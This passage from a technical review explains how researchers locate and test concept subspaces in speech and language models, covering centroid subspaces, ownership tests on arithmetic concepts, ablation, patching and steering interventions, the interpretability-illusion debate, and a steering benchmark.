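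The study also introduced a measure called *cumulative residual variance*, which accounts for how much variance each direction holds. It removes the speaker directions from the phone centroids one at a time, largest first, and records the share of the phone variance that remains after each removal. The score is the average of these shares, weighted by each direction's speaker variance. A score of 1 means the speaker directions are perpendicular to the phone subspace.

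For example, suppose two speaker directions account for 80 and 20 per cent of the speaker variance, and 10 per cent of the phone variance lies along one of them. If it lies along the larger direction, which is removed first, the remaining share of phone variance is 0.9 after each removal, so the score is 0.9. If it lies along the smaller one, the share is 1 after the first removal and 0.9 after the second, so the score is $0.8\times1+0.2\times0.9=0.98$.

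All six trained models in the study had high scores. Across the layers of each model, a higher score went with better phone recognition, with rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 in the five transformers. How evenly the phone centroids spread over their dimensions correlated more strongly with recognition, at 0.69 to 0.90 in all six models. The layers also differ in many other ways, so these correlations do not show that perpendicular subspaces cause better recognition.

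A more direct test is to remove one concept's subspace and measure the effect on the other concept. When Liu and colleagues removed all the speaker directions, the error rate of a speaker probe rose from 0.5 to 82.3 per cent, while that of a phone probe barely changed, from 25.2 to 25.4 per cent. They fitted the subspace to the same recordings on which they trained and tested the probes, which makes the removal of speaker information look more effective. They also fitted a speaker subspace to recordings of 251 other people and chose its size using a development set. On a separate test set, removing this subspace lowered the error rate for telling similar sound sequences apart across speakers from 4.22 to 4.01 per cent. The speaker directions therefore contained little information useful for this task.

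*Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) extends the idea to neighbouring sounds. It proposes that a single frame encodes the previous, current and next phones in mutually orthogonal subspaces, which would distinguish the same phone in different positions.

### Four tests on arithmetic

Phones and speakers vary independently, whereas many concepts depend on one another by definition. Kumar and colleagues studied this harder case with their arithmetic problems, using the same three models as before (Pythia, GPT-J and Llama). Their 108 concepts include the digits of the two numbers, the carries and the digits of the answer. They ran four tests on each *cell*, a combination of model, task, layer, concept and preprocessing setting:

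1. *Decodability*: does the centroid subspace have at least one direction that passes the permutation test?
2. *Shape*: do the activations inside the subspace follow a particular curve, such as a circle?
3. *Ownership*: does the evidence for that curve grow after the removal of related concepts?
4. *Causal use*: does changing the activation along the curve's directions change the model's answer?

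Without preprocessing, 1,445 of 1,620 cells (89 per cent) were decodable. Of the other 175, 155 had too few examples to test. As explained earlier, the permutation test is easy to pass.

Between 78 and 91 per cent of concept pairs also had overlapping subspaces, depending on the model and task, partly because many concepts are functions of the same digits. Kumar and colleagues counted a pair as overlapping if the smallest principal angle between its subspaces was more than 10 degrees below the fifth percentile for random subspaces of the same ranks.

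However, the criterion is easy to meet. For two subspaces of rank nine, the median rank in the study, the threshold is about 74 degrees. One pair of directions, one from each subspace, with a cosine of 0.28 is enough, although only 8 per cent of each direction's squared length lies along the other. The random subspaces also do not reflect the uneven variance of real activations, so centroid subspaces computed from shuffled labels would be a stricter baseline.

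### Testing the shape

To test for a shape, Kumar and colleagues describe each value $v$ of a concept by a short list of features $\phi(v)$. For a circle with period 10, the features are $\cos(2\pi v/10)$ and $\sin(2\pi v/10)$, which puts the digit 9 next to 0. They model the coordinates of an activation inside the subspace as

$$z=W^\top\phi(v)+\varepsilon ,$$

where $W$ places the shape in the subspace and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Averaging the probability of the data over the possible values of $W$ gives the *evidence* for the shape. This penalises features that do not improve the fit, so one can compare simple and complicated shapes.

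The candidates were six named shapes and a generic cubic curve. The *evidence gap* $g$ is the log evidence of the best named shape minus that of the cubic curve. A shape usually needed a gap of at least 5, at which the data are about 150 times as probable under the shape as under the cubic curve.

Among the 1,457 cells with a fit, a *ribbon* ranked first in 1,208 and a *torus* in 230. A ribbon is a helix whose radius changes with the value, and a torus combines two circles with different periods. A ribbon suits two-digit numbers because the number increases steadily while its last digit repeats. But the comparison only ranks seven candidate shapes, none of which allows each value's centroid to be placed freely, so the top-ranked shape may miss much of the structure.

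### Owned and inherited shapes

The ownership test uses lists of related concepts, written before the experiments. For the sum of the tens column in addition (2 + 1 = 3 in 23 + 17), the related concepts are the two tens digits. Kumar and colleagues project the subspaces of these related concepts out of the activations, fit the shape again and compute the new evidence gap, $g^\perp$. They call the shape *owned* if the gap has grown and *inherited* otherwise.

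Of 1,330 verdicts, 253 (19 per cent) were owned and 1,077 (81 per cent) were inherited.

| Kind of concept | Verdicts | Owned | Passed all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions of the two numbers, such as the larger one | 252 | 108 | 10 |
| Column sums including the incoming carry | 180 | 49 | 7 |
| Digits of the two numbers | 298 | 33 | 2 |
| Column sums without the carry | 151 | 30 | 7 |
| The two numbers | 124 | 25 | 17 |
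| Partial products | 98 | 5 | 3 |
| Sum | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Digits of the answer | 129 | 0 | 0 |
| Carries | 88 | 0 | 0 |

Some of these verdicts follow from arithmetic. The centroid for each last digit of a product is a weighted mean of the centroids for the products of the factors' last digits, so removing the subspace for those products also removes most or all of the subspace for the last digit. The shape of the last-digit subspace was inherited in all 30 cells with a verdict.

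The lists can also leave a shape unassigned to any concept. Kumar and colleagues test each number against its digits and each digit against its number. A digit's centroids are averages of the centroids for the numbers that contain it, so removing the number's subspace also removes most of the digit's. Each shape can then count as inherited from the other.

More generally, the rule can give the same verdict for a shape that has shrunk as for one that has disappeared. With the noise level and other settings fixed, the evidence gap is $g=q-k$, where $q$ is quadratic in the coordinates and $k$ is constant. Suppose $q=1000$ and $k=20$, so the gap is 980. If removing the related concepts halves the shape's size without changing its form, $q$ falls to 250 and the gap to 230. The shape still easily passes the threshold of 5, but the rule labels it "inherited".

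The study's diagnostics suggest that this often happens. For the twelve main concepts, the removal took out an average of 89 per cent of the variance in inherited cells, yet the fitted shape correlated with the concept's values about as well as before. The figure of 81 per cent therefore means that the related concepts account for at least some of the evidence, not that most shapes disappear without them.

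An owned verdict is more informative, because the evidence gap has to grow even though the removal discards part of the activation. But if the list is missing a relevant concept, a shape that comes from that concept can still appear to be owned.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Overlap and ownership only describe the activations. To test whether the model uses a subspace, we have to change the part of an activation inside it. Let $P=UU^\top$ be the projection onto the subspace. The main interventions are:

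- *Ablation* replaces the part inside the subspace with its average: $h\mapsto h-P(h-\bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the mean activation.
- *Patching* replaces it with the corresponding part of another example's activation, the donor $\tilde h$: $h\mapsto h+P(\tilde h-h)$.
- *Steering* usually adds a fixed vector $v$ from the subspace: $h\mapsto h+\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

In the example with cat, dog, car and bus, the subspace consists of the first three coordinates and the common mean is (0, 0, 0, 10). One cat activation is (2.3, 0.9, 0.1, 12), and a car donor is (−1.8, 0.2, 1.1, 9).

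| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Ablation | (0, 0, 0, 12) |
| Patching from the donor | (−1.8, 0.2, 1.1, 12) |
| Steering by the car centroid minus the cat centroid | (−1.7, −0.1, 1.1, 12) |

The fourth coordinate stays at 12 in every case. Patching copies the donor's exact position inside the subspace, whereas steering keeps the cat's deviation from its own centroid.

Ablation can reduce accuracy simply because the model has never processed such an activation. Patching is a more specific test because the model should give the donor input's answer, which random damage would rarely produce.

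All three interventions need a control. The usual one is to repeat the intervention on random subspaces of the same rank, but nine random directions out of 4,096 hold only about 0.2 per cent of the variance on average, so changing them barely alters the activation. A centroid subspace may hold far more of the variance, so a fairer comparison would use a subspace with similar variance, such as one spanned by some of the ordinary principal components.

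### What the arithmetic interventions found

Kumar and colleagues intervened at the final "=", just before the answer. They compared ablating the whole centroid subspace with ablating a smaller one, of at most five dimensions, that contains only the directions the fitted shape occupies. Averaged over the 1,330 cells, the first lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points and the second by 7.7. The smaller subspace accounted for 61 per cent of the effect, though this share ranged from 32 to 70 per cent across models and tasks.

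This does not show that the model uses the curve itself. Five directions chosen without reference to any shape might work equally well, and a comparison with the five leading singular directions would test this. The interventions also never move an activation along the curve.

The effects were usually largest in the middle of the network. For the main addition concepts in GPT-J, ablating the centroid subspace lowered accuracy by 53 points at layer 14 of 28, but by only 2 points at layer 4 and 12 points at layer 24. If the subspace mattered only for producing the answer token, we would expect the largest effect near the output. The model may still use the concept at layer 4 despite the small effect there, because later layers can retrieve the digits from earlier positions in the prompt.

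Patching had the expected effect too. For the main concepts, it raised the donor answer's score by 1.70 logits more than patching random subspaces did, and by 1.02 when limited to the shape's directions. (A logit is a token's score before the model converts it to a probability.)

Kumar and colleagues counted a cell as causally active if ablating the shape's directions changed the correct answer's score by at least 0.5 logits more than ablating the random controls did. About the same share of owned shapes (41 per cent) and inherited ones (42 per cent) met this threshold, so ownership did not predict use. That makes sense if concepts share directions, because changing a shared direction affects the output whichever concept we name it after.

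Only 46 of the 1,330 cells passed all four tests. This reflects the strict standard for shape as much as anything about the model, because a cell needed the highest grade of evidence for its shape to pass, and 911 cells lacked it. The 46 cells come from only 26 combinations of model, task, layer and concept, some of which passed under more than one preprocessing setting.

The tens column sum at layer 20 of GPT-J is one of the cells that passed. Removing the two tens digits reduced the variance in its coordinates by 70 per cent, but the evidence gap rose from 29,580 to 55,758. Ablating the shape's directions lowered accuracy by 35.5 points, compared with 56.6 for the whole subspace. This is good evidence that the model encodes the column sum in addition to the digits and that its answers depend on these directions.

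### Patching can activate a dormant path

A patch can have the predicted effect even if the model does not normally use the patched direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for French and −1 for German, but no later part of the model uses it. The second coordinate is 0 for both languages, but setting it to 1 would make the model switch to French. The first direction is called *disconnected* and the second *dormant*.

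Now patch a French donor (1, 0) into a German activation (−1, 0):

| Patched subspace | Result | Does the output change to French? |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | No |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | No |
| The diagonal (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | Yes |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | No |

Patching along the diagonal works because the two activations differ in the first coordinate, and therefore along the diagonal, and moving along the diagonal also changes the second coordinate. The patch sets the second coordinate to 1, a value it had in neither example. A researcher who saw only the third row might conclude that the model stores the language along the diagonal.

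Makelov and colleagues found such a direction inside a feed-forward layer, in a task where the model has to work out which of two people receives something. Patching the direction appeared to change the model's information about the order of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They found the direction by searching for patches with the desired effect on the output, and such a search can easily combine disconnected and dormant directions.

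Feed-forward layers have many disconnected directions because their hidden activations have more dimensions than their output. If the hidden layer is four times as wide as the output, at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues argue that patching is less prone to this problem in the residual stream. They also found a direction there that did encode name order, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the model's mechanism.

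*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) contests this interpretation, and Makelov and colleagues themselves note an equivalent description. In the example, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) both distinguish French from German, and their effects on the output cancel. On this view, the diagonal does carry the concept, and the patch disrupts the cancellation between two real paths. Either way, the patch does not show how the model normally chooses the language.

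The centroid method offers some protection because it does not choose directions by their effect on the output. In the example, the centroids are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the method returns the first coordinate. Patching that coordinate has no effect, which is the correct result. But sampling noise can still tilt a direction, and keeping only some of the directions can separate two paths that normally cancel. Random subspaces do not control for this either, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, because they are unlikely to contain the required combination.

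### Steering with points from the subspace

Another test of a subspace is whether its points make the model produce the concept. Appapogu and colleagues built MAXBENCH around this test, and *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* proposes the same approach. They draw a random point $s$ from the subspace and blend it into the activation $h$ while the model answers an unrelated request:

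$$s=b+Lz,\qquad h\mapsto(1-\alpha)h+\alpha s .$$

Here $L$ is the basis of the subspace, $b$ is the offset and $z$ is a list of random numbers. If the subspace captures animals well, the responses should mention animals, and different points should produce different animals.

A language model gives each response three scores, for whether it contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the original request. A fourth score measures how varied the animals, countries or other values are across all the responses. Each score runs from 0 to 2, and the overall score is their harmonic mean, which falls sharply if any one of them is low.

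The benchmark compares ten methods on six concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years) in four models, although the curve-fitting method was tested only on days. These are some of the results for the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, with standard deviations:

| Method | Concept score | Diversity | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise centroid differences | 1.64 ± 0.27 | 1.53 ± 0.15 | 1.59 ± 0.11 |
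| Factor analysis | 1.64 ± 0.26 | 1.52 ± 0.15 | 1.58 ± 0.11 |
| Linear probe | 1.50 ± 0.31 | 1.49 ± 0.20 | 1.54 ± 0.12 |
| Ordinary PCA | 1.59 ± 0.29 | 1.51 ± 0.17 | 1.58 ± 0.11 |
| Random points around the mean | 1.12 ± 0.41 | 1.53 ± 0.27 | 1.39 ± 0.29 |
| One mean-difference direction | 0.63 ± 0.20 | 1.42 ± 0.27 | 1.04 ± 0.16 |
| Prompting | 0.67 ± 0.34 | 0.90 ± 0.37 | 0.98 ± 0.32 |

Pairwise centroid differences, which give the same directions as the centroid method with equal class weights, have the highest overall score. But they score only 0.01 higher than PCA and 0.05 higher than linear probes. Both gaps are less than half a standard deviation, so the results do not show that this method is better. Appapogu and colleagues also report each method at its best rank for each concept, which slightly favours methods that can be tested at several ranks.

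The gap between 1.59 and 1.04 probably comes mostly from the offset rather than from the number of directions. The single-direction method has no offset, while the four methods at the top of the table use the mean activation as theirs. Those four methods did much worse with an offset of zero, but their scores changed little between rank 1 and rank 16.

The offset matters because it contains what all animals have in common, which centring removes from the directions. In the cat, dog, car and bus example, a point drawn without the offset might be (2, 1, 0, 0), while every real centroid has a fourth coordinate of 10. Blending such a point into the original activation mostly shrinks that activation.

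Random points around the mean, which ignore the centroid directions, still scored 1.39. The responses were as diverse as those from the centroid subspace, but fewer were about the concept. Random points did much worse in the other three models, so the centroid directions matter more there.

The centroid subspace also led Gemma-3-1B to mention animals outside the list used to fit the subspace, with a count of 72 compared with 41 for the single direction. This is weak evidence that the directions generalise to new animals, because a good offset alone may make the model write about animals in general.

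Prompting the model to include the concept worked poorly in Gemma-3-1B, but in the larger models it beat every steering method when scores were averaged over the concepts. For days alone, steering with a curve through the seven centroids scored 1.93 in Gemma-3-27B, slightly above prompting at 1.87. In Llama-3.1-8B, the curve scored 1.71, below centroid differences (1.81) and prompting (1.86).

A high score shows that points in the subspace can make the model produce the concept, but not that the model uses the subspace on ordinary inputs. Random points can combine coordinates in ways that no real input does, and so activate a path through the model that is dormant on real inputs.

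### A subspace built from the prompt

Stronger evidence that the model uses the subspace comes from transferring a specific relationship between examples. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a reverse dictionary task, in which the model sees several descriptions with the matching words and then has to name the object in a new description. With 24 examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1 70B gave exactly the right word 88 per cent of the time.

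They did not use class centroids. Instead, they looked for directions along which the activations for different objects kept the same arrangement across the middle and late layers. They then replaced part of the prompt with misleading content and patched in the subspace component from the intact prompt. If $p$ is the probability of the correct word, the recovered share is

$$\frac{\log p_{\text{patched}}-\log p_{\text{corrupted}}}{\log p_{\text{intact}}-\log p_{\text{corrupted}}} .$$

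At the best layers, patching recovered 91 per cent when the example descriptions were wrong, 88 per cent when the example words were wrong and 98 per cent when the new description was wrong. Patching random subspaces of the same size recovered far less.

Removing the subspace reduced performance but did not make it collapse. At the most affected layers, the log-probability of the correct word fell by more than 1, which cuts the probability to less than 37 per cent of its original value. Keeping only the subspace preserved nearly all performance, except in the final layers. The subspace was therefore almost sufficient for the task but not strictly necessary, which suggests the model has other ways to reach the answer.

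In the transfer test, Xu and colleagues measured the difference between two objects' activations inside the subspace for a prompt with one set of examples, then added that difference to an activation from a prompt with other examples. Because the subspace changes somewhat with the prompt, they first learned a rotation between the two versions, then tested it on different objects. The edit shifted the model's preference from the original word towards the new one almost as strongly as a patch within the same prompt did.

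This result is more convincing than the ablation because general damage would not favour one particular word. The random subspaces again matched the real one in size but not necessarily in variance, so they are weaker controls for the other experiments. The same transfer test would work for a centroid subspace. The experimenter would compute the difference between two class centroids in one kind of text, add it to activations from another kind, and check whether the output changes to the second class.
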